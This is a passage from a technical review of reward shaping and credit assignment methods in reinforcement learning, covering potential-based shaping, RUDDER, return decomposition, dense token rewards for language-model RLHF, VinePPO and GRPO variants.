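The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks, which found that the time to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task if the initial estimates are below their optimal values. If the estimates start too high and the environment is deterministic, that time stays polynomial, because the agent tries another action whenever one turns out worse than estimated. A potential that is too low can therefore make the agent search for a very long time, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

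### Final states and changing potentials

The cancellation fails if a final state has a non-zero potential, because no later step subtracts it. Suppose a robot's episode can end at a charger, which gives no reward, or at the goal, which gives a reward of 1. A designer who measures progress by distance from the start might assign a potential of 0 to the start, 3 to the charger and 1 to the goal. Without a discount, the total reward is then 3 for ending at the charger and 2 for ending at the goal, so the robot learns to go to the charger. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero where training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

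A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the agent loses, on leaving a state, the same number it gained on arriving there:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

The subscripts mark when the agent reached each state. If the designer's code used the latest potential for both terms, the gains and losses would no longer match. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't extend to changing potentials, because no single set of initial estimates can replace them.

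Common features of deep reinforcement learning can also disturb the cancellation. Many training programs clip each reward to lie between −1 and 1. If the potential rises by 3 in one step and falls by 1 in each of the next three, clipping changes the total from 0 to −2. A replay buffer, which stores old experience for reuse, may hold rewards computed from an outdated potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that change the reward during training. It lists replay buffers and reward normalisation among the features under which a guarantee must still hold, and it treats as unresolved the relation between how fast the reward adapts and how stable the learner is.

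### Advice about actions

A potential on states can't directly express advice such as "turn right here". Wiewiora and two co-authors extended the method to potentials $\Phi(s,a)$ that also depend on the action. Summing the added rewards then leaves $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its estimates before choosing. Suppose an adviser gives a potential of 0.9 to the third option, which is right, and 0 to the wrong one. Their estimates, 0.9 and 0.1 without the added rewards, become 0 and 0.1. An agent that doesn't add the potentials back will pick the wrong option.

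Most people would find it easier to give advice as a plain reward than as a potential, for example +1 for every move right or down in a grid whose goal is at the bottom right. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such reward into a potential. While it trains, the agent also learns a second value function $\Phi$, whose reward is the advice with its sign reversed. Once $\Phi$ is accurate, $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if $\Phi$ starts at zero, the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions.

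*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies an error in the proof. The current $\Phi_t(s,a)$ remains after cancellation, and its starting value of zero matters only for the first step. Once $\Phi$ has settled, the agent in effect receives the raw advice as an ordinary reward, the kind of reward that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles.

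They tested the method on a two-by-two grid with an adviser that gave +1 for moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding $\Phi_t$ back before each choice restored the best policy, but with a good adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes $\Phi$ more negative as training goes on, so the latest correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping added, which discourages the actions the adviser recommends.

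Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns $Q$ from the true reward and $\Phi$ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the advice has no direct influence, and the agent can correct any bad habits it picked up. In a 20 by 20 grid and a pole-balancing task, the agent learned faster with good advice than without advice. Knowing how good the advice was helped the researchers choose how quickly to fade it. In the small grid, they faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer with an untested adviser would have to guess how many episodes to use.

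### How much data a good guess can save

The results so far are mostly about keeping the best policy unchanged. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked how much data prior knowledge can save. They started from an exploration algorithm called UCBVI, which adds a bonus to the estimated return of each action. The bonus shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, an algorithm with no other knowledge has to allow for returns as high as $H$, so its bonuses start large and take a long time to shrink.

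Their version uses a guess $\tilde V(s)$ at the optimal value, and assumes that the guess is never too low by more than a factor $\beta$:

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

The algorithm scales the bonuses by the guess and caps the estimated value of each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Suppose the guess is 0.1 for every state in one wing of a maze, and $\beta$ is 2. The cap there is 0.2, so an agent that can earn 0.5 elsewhere has no reason to search the wing. In Gupta and colleagues' illustration, the agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a good guess halves the area it has to explore.

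They measure the saving by regret, the total return the agent loses over all its episodes by not playing optimally from the start. Their upper limit on regret has two parts. One grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes and depends on the task and the quality of the guess. The other grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for the original algorithm, but counts only the states that the guess could not rule out. If the guess rules out most states, the limit can be far lower. A good guess also replaces a factor of $H$ in the limit with the largest value of $\beta\tilde V$. The saving comes mainly from leaving parts of the task unexplored, whereas the saving Cheng and colleagues obtained from their heuristic came from a shorter horizon.

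The result doesn't prove that potential-based rewards save data, because the algorithm never adds the guess to the reward as a potential. The algorithm also needs to count visits to every state, which is impossible for a robot with cameras or a language model. Gupta and colleagues say that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may be biased.

### What the agent learns before training ends

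The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns the true returns of policies and doesn't determine which policy a network will have after limited training. Two equally valid potentials can lead to very different policies at that point. A poor potential can add a lot of noise. Suppose the designer mistakenly sets the potential before the fourth choice to 10. Each option at that choice then gets a credit of −9 after a success and −10 after a failure, whereas a baseline of 0.5 would give +0.5 and −0.5. The average effect on the policy is still zero, but the squared size of the credits is about 360 times as large, so the agent needs about 360 times as many episodes to average out the noise. A learned baseline would eventually remove the error, but the agent would need data to learn it first.

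Even the ideal potential can fail. Müller and Kudenko looked at the first time a Q-learning agent tries an action, when all its estimates still equal the same number $Q_0$. The update raises the action's estimate only if the shaped reward $R'$ satisfies

$$R' > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

With $V^*$ as the potential, the best action earns exactly 0. If the agent's value estimates start at 1, the estimate for even the best action falls when the agent tries it, so the agent has to try every action, perhaps many times, before it can tell them apart. If the estimates start at −1 and the discount is 0.95, any action that earns more than −0.05 raises its own estimate. Far from the goal in a large grid, wrong moves also earn more than −0.05, so the agent may keep repeating whichever move it tried first.

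The experiment used a grid of 25 by 25 squares. With $V^*$ as the potential, agents whose value estimates started at 1 or −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps. An agent that started at 0 converged quickly but took many more steps to become steady. Starting slightly pessimistically, 0.01 away from zero, fixed this.

They propose adding a constant $c$ to the potential of every non-final state. This changes each ordinary reward by $(\gamma - 1)c$, so the designer can choose $c$ to make steps that make progress earn more than the threshold and all other steps earn less. In a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they tried three starting estimates with several constants. For each starting estimate, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

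The same remedy was less reliable when every step carried a penalty of 1. To offset that penalty at a discount factor of 0.95, the designer must lower every non-final potential by 20. Final states must stay at zero, so the last step of every episode receives an extra reward of 20, even when training cuts the episode off at the 250-step limit. Some runs found the best policy very quickly, but others got stuck moving back and forth around a square where an episode had once run out of time.

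A discount also penalizes small steps forward. At a discount of 0.99, an agent that advances from a potential of 50 to 50.3 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.3 − 50, or about −0.2. Other shaping rewards offset this penalty over the whole episode, but an untrained agent sees only the immediate penalty. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially, so that the shaping reward for a step of a given size has the same sign wherever the agent is.

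With these changes, shaping also helped a neural network on two small standard tasks. In a pole-balancing task, the potential rose as the pole got closer to upright. Agents learned faster and reached a better policy than an unshaped agent when the constant left the rewards unchanged or lowered them, but could barely balance the pole when it raised them. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the potential was the car's speed. Only two of the settings solved the task reliably, and the best was the one that offset the penalty of 1 per step, as the paper's analysis predicts. Both results are averages over ten training runs, and both tasks are far smaller than the ones where designers most need help.

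Forbes and colleagues tested a much harder case, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They gave their agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, because without one it rarely finds any reward in the game. This bonus can lead an agent to seek danger because it is novel, so they tried three existing methods of keeping the bonus from changing the best policy. One was PIES. The other two give the agent the bonus and subtract it later, and one of them subtracts it all on the last step of the episode. None of the three did better than an agent that kept the bonus. Part of the reason may be that a large deduction at the end of a long episode is itself a delayed reward.

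Their own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would make the agent prefer an action that is not the best under the game's rewards, or reject one that is. Agents trained with ADOPS did better in the game than agents trained with the unmodified bonus. The ideal form of the rule uses the true optimal values, but in practice the agent has to use its networks' estimates of them.

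## Dividing a final reward among earlier steps

Return decomposition learns from finished episodes, whereas a designer writing a potential has to guess in advance which states are promising. A model learns to predict an episode's return from its states and actions, and each step receives a share of the return according to how much it contributed to that prediction.

In the ten-choice task, splitting the reward for a success evenly gives each choice 0.1. A model fitted to many episodes can instead give 0.9 to the right option at the third choice, 0.1 to the wrong option there, and 0 to every other choice.

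### Making the expected future reward zero

The best-known method comes from Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*. They split an action's expected return into the reward it brings immediately and the rewards expected later, $\kappa$:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s_t, a_t] + \kappa_t$$

When the only reward comes at the end, $\kappa$, the expected sum of rewards after the immediate one, makes up nearly all of $Q^\pi$. If $\kappa$ were zero at every step, the agent could judge an action by its average immediate reward.

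Moving rewards around within an episode doesn't change which policies are best, provided that every episode keeps the same total and there is no discount. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two versions of a task return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. An even split also passes this test, so return equivalence says nothing about whether the right steps get the credit. For that, they prove that $\kappa$ is zero at every step exactly when the average reward equals the change in expected return since the step before:

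$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the action-value function for the original task, where the reward is delayed. A step that raises the expected return by 0.4 should immediately earn a reward of 0.4, and a step that leaves the expected return unchanged should earn 0.

RUDDER estimates these changes with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. After every step, the network predicts the return of the whole episode. If $g_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, and $g_0 = 0$, the step's reward is

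$$\hat r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

These rewards add up to the last prediction, $g_T$, which may differ from the actual return, $G$. RUDDER therefore adds $G - g_T$ at the end, so that every episode keeps its original total reward.

With exact predictions in the ten-choice task, the right option at the third choice earns +0.4 and the wrong one −0.4, as under potential-based shaping. The correction equals what the last choice earned under shaping. The rewards differ only in that the first choice now earns 0.5 whichever option the agent takes, because the prediction rises from 0 to the average return. But here the model has learned the rewards from data.

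Learning how to divide the reward is hard because late states often record what happened earlier. If an agent still holds a key at the end of the episode, the model can predict the return from the last state alone and give no reward for picking up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this problem by feeding the model the changes between consecutive steps. For video games, they use the difference between two frames along with the current frame.

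RUDDER uses an LSTM because an ordinary network has to predict the return afresh from every state, and each small error then becomes a false reward. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same until something important happens, and errors shared by neighbouring predictions cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The paper still lists false rewards among RUDDER's limitations, along with the LSTM's trouble with very long sequences.

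### RUDDER's results

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent can walk to a bomb for a good chance of a large reward at the end, but earns small immediate rewards for walking away. In another, the agent makes one important choice and then wanders at random through a tree, collecting unrelated rewards that hide the effect of the choice. In the last, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The best pair gives an immediate reward of -50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while every other pair gives an immediate reward of 50.

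Over 100 trials per setting, RUDDER needed fewer episodes than the other methods tested to reach 90% of the best possible return. Those methods included temporal-difference methods in all three tasks and potential-based shaping in the third. RUDDER's advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. Because the tasks were designed around the other methods' weaknesses, the results are little guide to how large the gain would be on other tasks.

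The researchers added RUDDER to the policy gradient algorithm PPO and trained it on 52 Atari games with three random seeds each. RUDDER learned faster than plain PPO on average in 32 games and more slowly in 20. It finished with higher scores in 29 and lower in 23. If each game were a coin toss, RUDDER would finish ahead in 29 or more about a quarter of the time. The comparison was a little unfair to RUDDER because it used settings tuned for plain PPO.

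RUDDER's gains were clearest in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, four games the researchers selected for their long delays. In Bowling, which gives its reward late, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards come quickly, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

### Finding key events in ten demonstrations

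RUDDER also needs some successes to learn from. Demonstrations can provide them, but an LSTM needs many. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaced the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the stretches that related proteins share.

The method first groups changes in the state into a small number of event types, ideally around 20, such as gaining a log. It then lines up the demonstrations so that shared events fall in the same positions, giving more weight to matches between rare events. This produces a profile, a table that scores each event at each position. During training, the method aligns the agent's events so far with the profile and turns any change in the alignment score into a reward, scaled to the size of the original return. A correction at the end again keeps the total reward unchanged.

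Patil and colleagues trained an alignment model and an LSTM on two, five or ten episodes of a corridor task in which an agent had to fetch a key and open a chest. They counted a key event as detected if its reward was above the average for its episode. The alignment model detected 96% of key events, compared with 46% for the LSTM. In two grid worlds with four and eight rooms, Align-RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than RUDDER and three methods of learning from demonstrations when there were at most ten demonstrations.

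The hardest test of Align-RUDDER was mining a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long series of tools and materials. The agent received a reward only for the diamond. Align-RUDDER extracted 31 sub-tasks from the ten shortest successful human demonstrations, and the trained agent got a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. Although this rate is low, it requires an average success rate of about 80% on each of the 31 sub-tasks. At 50% each, the agent would get a diamond less than once in a billion attempts.

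Besides redistributing rewards, the system trained separate agents to learn the sub-tasks by imitating the demonstrations before any reinforcement learning. Within each sub-task, the reward still came at the end. The method relies on the demonstrators following a common strategy. If their demonstrations share no events, the final correction contains the whole reward, which is as delayed as before.

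### Fitting step rewards that add up to the return

A simpler approach, which the learner in Jia and colleagues' theorem also uses, doesn't predict the return at each step. It fits a single reward function $\hat r(s,a)$ to the episodes' returns by minimising the average of

$$\Big(G - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

In the ten-choice task, the fit shows that the right option at the third choice is worth 0.8 more than the wrong one and that no other choice matters. It doesn't determine which choices should receive any constant part of the return. Giving the third choice 0.9 for the right option and 0.1 for the wrong one fits as well as giving the first choice 0.5 and the third +0.4 or −0.4, and both versions favour the same option.

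The sum can go wrong when steps depend on each other. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it takes a key and then picks the right door, and it does each independently half of the time. The best-fitting sum gives 0.5 for the right door even when the agent has no key. A sequence model handles this case correctly. Its prediction starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 when the agent takes the key, and reaches 1 when the agent then picks the right door. If the agent doesn't take the key, the prediction falls to 0 and stays there whichever door the agent picks.

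Including the key in the state would let the sum fit the outcomes perfectly, but it would bring back the problem of late states that record earlier events. A reward function that gives 1 for opening the right door with the key, and nothing for taking the key, matches the outcome of every episode, but it is the same as the original delayed reward. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so assigning the whole reward to the last token always fits the outcomes.

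Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, were concerned with the cost of the fit, which requires the model to process every step of an episode to use one return. Their cheaper version picks $K$ of the $T$ steps at random and scales up their sum:

$$\Big(G - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of sampled steps. The scaled sum is right on average but varies with the sample, and squaring the error turns that variation into a penalty. Ren and colleagues show that the penalty equals

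$$T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the step rewards within an episode. The method therefore prefers smooth rewards, and more so when $K$ is small.

At $K = 1$, the method splits each episode's return evenly among its steps, then gives each action the average of its shares over the episodes that contain it. The averaging makes this more useful than an even split of one episode. In the ten-choice task, the right option at the third choice gets 0.09, the wrong one gets 0.01, and every option at the other choices gets 0.05. The right option gets more than the wrong one, but the difference of 0.08 is a tenth of its proper size. Sampling five of the ten steps raises the difference to 0.4, and using all ten gives the full 0.8.

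Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They withheld the usual step rewards and gave their total only at the end. Their method, sampling 64 steps at a time, generally learned faster than RUDDER and the averaged even split, and usually reached better policies. A version without the smoothing penalty did worse in most tasks, so smoothing seems to improve results as well as save computation. These tasks suit the method well because the final reward was a sum of step rewards.

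### Splitting the score of a written answer

A language model trained on human preferences often gets its reward from a reward model, a network that gives each finished answer a single score. Several methods are designed to extract more detailed feedback from that network without new labels.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's attention weights. These are the weights with which the network combines information from different tokens, and the method takes them from the last layer, at the point where the network produces its score. A token with 5% of the attention gets 5% of the score. They compared this with the usual reward at the end and with an even split, and averaged the reward over the course of training:

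| Task | Attention | End only | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

In 69% of comparisons, an automatic judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention weights to the one trained with a final reward. But the even split, which gives every token the same share, achieved about 86% of the improvement in reward that attention weights did. When the researchers forced the film reviews to be longer, training with a final reward often collapsed, while every method that spread the reward out stayed stable. Much of the benefit in longer texts may therefore come from having rewards nearby, whether or not they fall on the tokens that mattered.

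Attention weights are never negative, so even the worst sentence in an answer that scores well overall earns a positive reward. The proof that the best policy stays the same also has a problem. Chan and colleagues write the shares as changes in a potential, but this potential depends on the score and attention weights of the finished answer, whereas the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires a potential that depends only on the text so far. The shares still add up to the score, so the ranking of whole answers doesn't change, but the credit for individual tokens may be wrong.

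When PPO assigns credit to a token, it ignores the rewards before that token, which is sound only if the token can't affect them. When the final score is divided according to attention, it can, because new tokens can change the share that goes to earlier ones. Suppose one continuation of a text scores 1.0, with 50% of the attention on the existing text. A better continuation scores 1.1, with 60% of the attention on the existing text. The new tokens share 0.5 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so the better continuation gets less credit.

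Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this by scoring the answer after every token and rewarding each token with the change in score:

$$\hat r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. This is potential-based shaping with the reward model's running score as the potential, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. For the question of whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, most of the reward goes to the word "Yes" at the start of the answer.

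Unlike RUDDER's network, the reward model was trained to score only finished answers, so its score for half an answer is not a prediction of the final score. For example, an answer that opens with an objection that it then refutes may lose reward at first, even though the opening is good, and regain it later.

Li and colleagues added the method to PPO with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward model's score rose in all six comparisons on question answering and summarization. They also asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives its wins minus its losses, in percentage points:

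| Starting model and task | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, questions | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA 3, questions | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, questions | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| LLaMA, summaries | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| LLaMA 3, summaries | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, summaries | +31.0 | +44.0 |

The margin grew a lot in three cases and hardly changed in the others. Dividing the reward according to attention weights got a lower reward-model score than plain PPO in all four of these comparisons that included it, which conflicts with Chan and colleagues' results. In a separate test with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, one combination with RED became more helpful, but its share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%.

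Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward to preserve the total. RED still beat a single final reward when the noise was as large as the normal variation in rewards between tokens, so its better results don't prove that the credit given to each token was accurate. Li and colleagues did not test mathematics or code, where they expect token rewards to help little because the method can't accurately reward a whole step of reasoning.

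*SCAR* (2025) divides the reward using Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) explains that SCAR starts from the same single score at the final token and spreads it over the answer. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total, over all the orders in which the parts could be put together. Suppose an answer has two phrases, which score 0.2 and 0.4 on their own and 1.0 together. The first phrase adds 0.2 if it is put in first and 0.6 if it is put in second, so it gets the average, 0.4. The second phrase gets 0.6. RED takes the phrases in their written order, so it would give them 0.2 and 0.8.

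Shapley values divide credit more evenly among parts that only work together, but calculating them exactly for 100 tokens would require scoring about $10^{30}$ combinations. Any practical version therefore has to group tokens or estimate the values. Shapley values also depend on the finished answer, so they have the same problem as attention weights if the training algorithm ignores earlier rewards.

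### Progress scores for agents

For a language model that acts over many turns, a progress score can serve the same purpose as RUDDER's predicted return. Zhang describes one such method, SPA-RL, in which a small network estimates how much each step adds to progress on the task.

*T2SPO* (2026) gets its progress scores without training a new network. It stores successful episodes and gives them as examples to TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts numbers from tables. TabPFN estimates how far the agent is from success, and T2SPO uses these estimates to give individual steps extra credit. As the agent succeeds more often, T2SPO adds new episodes to the examples but leaves TabPFN's parameters fixed. The agent also keeps its reward for completing the task. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, T2SPO had higher overall success rates than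 the reported GRPO baselines with models of two sizes.

### When a step predicts success without causing it

All these methods learn from what correlates with success, which may not be what causes it. Suppose half of the stored episodes in the ten-choice task come from an early version of the agent and half from a later one. The later version takes the right third option 90% of the time, and it also takes option A at the second choice 90% of the time. The early version does each only 10% of the time. The second choice has no effect on success, but option A is a sign that the later, better version was playing. An accurate sequence model therefore raises its prediction from 0.50 to about 0.76 after option A. This gives option A a credit of about 0.26 and leaves only 0.14 for the right third option after it.

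How much this matters depends on the learning algorithm. If it adds up all the rewards from the second choice onwards, later rewards cancel the false one. If it uses only the immediate reward, as one form of RUDDER does, the agent will prefer A, and would do so even if A carried a small penalty. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same applies to the sum of all rewards, but much of the speed comes from ignoring the later ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe a form that estimates the remaining $\kappa$ and corrects for it, but it is less simple.

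The least-squares fit avoids this mistake because it estimates the effects of all ten choices together, and the second choice doesn't improve the prediction once the third is known. But if the agent always took A together with the right third option, any division of the 0.8 between them would fit the data equally well. Only more varied behaviour could separate their effects.

Align-RUDDER has less information to work with because its profile comes only from successes. It can reward an event that all ten players went through even if the diamond didn't require it. Patil and colleagues accept that rewarding inessential events may not speed up learning, and rely on return equivalence to keep the best policy unchanged. RED assigns credit for the reward model's score, which may itself rest on a correlation. If human raters tended to prefer answers that open confidently, a confident opening would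 earn its reward immediately, even when the answer is wrong.

Some researchers try to use knowledge about causes. *Latent Reward* (2024), for example, uses a language model's knowledge of the task to filter out irrelevant information. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) proposes moving rewards back to the events that explain an outcome, and then to whatever explains those events. If an explanation were wrong, the reward would still go to the wrong events.

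Zhang shows that when logs omit something relevant, no amount of logged data may be enough to determine an action's effect. For example, an operator might see a warning light that the logs don't mention. The light is on half of the time, the operator presses button 1 when it is on and button 0 when it is off, and every attempt succeeds. It could be that button 1 always works and button 0 works only when the light is off, or that button 0 always works and button 1 works only when the light is on. The logs would be identical, but pressing button 1 instead of button 0 would raise the average chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by the same amount in the second. To find out which is true, someone has to restore the same situation, including the light, and press the other button.

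## Estimating a step's value by repeating the task from that point

If an agent can return to an earlier point in a task, a designer can measure what a step was worth without training a model to predict it. The agent carries on several times from the point just before the step, and several times from the point just after it. The step's credit is the change in the average result. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, this is

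$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

where $K$ is the number of continuations from each point and $R_k$ is the final reward of the $k$-th. At the last step, the actual reward takes the place of $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. Averages over random samples like these are called Monte Carlo estimates. They are noisy but have no systematic error, because the continuations come from the agent's own policy.

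In the ten-choice task, about 10 of 20 continuations succeed from the point before the third choice, and about 18 of 20 succeed after the right option. The estimated credit for that option averages 0.4, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/20 + 0.09/20}$, or about 0.13. The second choice, which doesn't matter, gets a credit that averages zero with a standard error of about 0.16. Running 20 continuations from each of ten points (the start and after each of the first nine choices) takes 200 extra rollouts per episode, and halving the errors would take 800.

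The designer could have used those rollouts as ordinary training episodes instead. For the second choice, the whole return minus 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. Running 20 continuations from each point cuts that to a tenth, 0.025, while averaging over 201 ordinary episodes would cut it to less than a hundredth. Counted in rollouts alone, the direct method is less efficient in this task. It is more likely to be worthwhile when continuations take little compute, since they start partway through and the agent doesn't train on them, or when the designer has few tasks and wants to learn more from each one.

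### VinePPO

A language model solving a mathematics problem can return to any point in its solution by re-reading the text up to that point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this to replace the value network in PPO. The method splits each solution into reasoning steps, generates nine continuations from each point between steps, and gives every token in a step that step's credit.

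The researchers first tested PPO's value networks. The networks explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, a standard overall measure by which they looked well trained. To check individual steps, the researchers generated 256 continuations from each step and treated the average return as its true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, the value network's accuracy rose gradually to 65%, while averaging nine continuations gave an accuracy of 70% to 90%.

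The network did much worse at comparing steps. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training. A network can predict returns fairly well by recognising which problems are hard, without identifying which steps helped. The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but less so for later steps, which are more varied.

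The accuracy test makes estimates from nine continuations look both better and worse than they are. The average of nine continuations is always a multiple of one ninth, and no such multiple falls within the test's 0.05 margin of 0.5, so the estimate for a step from which the model has an even chance of success can never count as correct. The high overall accuracy must come mostly from steps where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

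VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues also timed it against PPO on the same hardware:

| Model size | Time per iteration | Training steps to match PPO's best | Total time to match PPO's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | up to 5 times PPO's | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
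| 7 billion | up to 2 times PPO's | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

For the smaller model, going from one continuation to three and then nine raised accuracy and shortened the total time. VinePPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a value network, which takes 112 gigabytes during training for the 7-billion-parameter model. VinePPO differed from PPO only in how it estimated values, and the researchers had tuned all the other settings for PPO, so this is good evidence that better credit assignment caused the gain.

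The comparison with GRPO is less even. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, but VinePPO generated many more to estimate values. GRPO might have narrowed the gap if it had trained on as many answers as VinePPO generated.

### Fewer restarts

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many points the model restarts from. Running nine continuations from every token of a 500-token solution takes 4,500 rollouts, while running nine from each of ten reasoning steps takes 90. Longer segments require even fewer rollouts. Zhang describes SPO, a method that cuts a solution where the reasoning moves on to a different sub-problem. All the tokens in a segment share the same credit, even if only one of them contains a mistake. This may not matter much, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

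A tree reduces how much text the model has to generate by using each result several times. Suppose a solution has three segments, and the model writes three versions of the first, three continuations of each of those, and three endings for each of the resulting nine. This makes 27 complete solutions from 39 segments, whereas 27 separate solutions would need 81. Each first segment's value is the average result of the nine solutions that contain it, and each second segment's value is the average result of three. TEMPO, another method in Zhang's survey, branches at points where the model could have gone different ways and passes the results back up the tree. Solutions from a tree are less varied, because the 27 solutions have only three different openings.

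### The step rewards already in GRPO

Attempts in an ordinary GRPO group can form a tree by accident, because some of them may begin with the same tokens. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that GRPO in effect gives those shared tokens a step reward equal to the average outcome of the attempts that share them. This works because making a shared token more likely is the same change to the model for each of those attempts. The update therefore depends only on the sum of their advantages, which stays the same when each advantage is replaced with the average.

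In their example, six attempts earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth begin with the same three tokens. These three attempts have advantages of about +1.55, −1.11 and −1.11, which average −0.22. GRPO therefore makes the shared opening less likely, even though the best attempt began with it.

The proof assumes that the algorithm makes one update per batch of attempts and averages over all tokens in the group at once. The original GRPO formula averages within each answer first, but common software averages over all tokens.

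The theorem describes what GRPO already does, so it adds no information. After an attempt diverges from the others, each of its tokens still gets the credit of the whole attempt. In the ten-choice task, there are eight ways to make the first three choices, so in a group of eight attempts, each way occurs once on average. The step reward for the third choice is then usually based on one or two outcomes.

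When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six answers, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had at least two answers that began the same way, though sharing only the first token was enough to count. The proportion of each answer that overlapped with another grew during training, as the model's answers became more alike.

Sullivan and Koller also consider it a flaw that the update to a shared opening counts once for every attempt that contains it. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the update by the number of those attempts. The repetition has a purpose, though, because an opening that the model writes more often has more effect on its average reward. After the division, the update no longer follows the gradient of that average.

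λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models, two settings and five benchmarks. Its largest gain over GRPO was in one setting where its average accuracy was 55.8%, against 48.4% for GRPO. The model had scored 51.8% before either kind of training, so part of that gain came from avoiding the drop that occurred with GRPO. In another comparison, the average fell from 10.0% to 9.7%.

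### Grouping attempts by repeated states

An agent in a simulated house or shop often reaches the same situation by different routes. A method called GiGPO uses these coincidences to compare steps without any extra rollouts. As *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it collects every step in a group of attempts at which the agent saw exactly the same observation. It then compares the returns from that step onwards:

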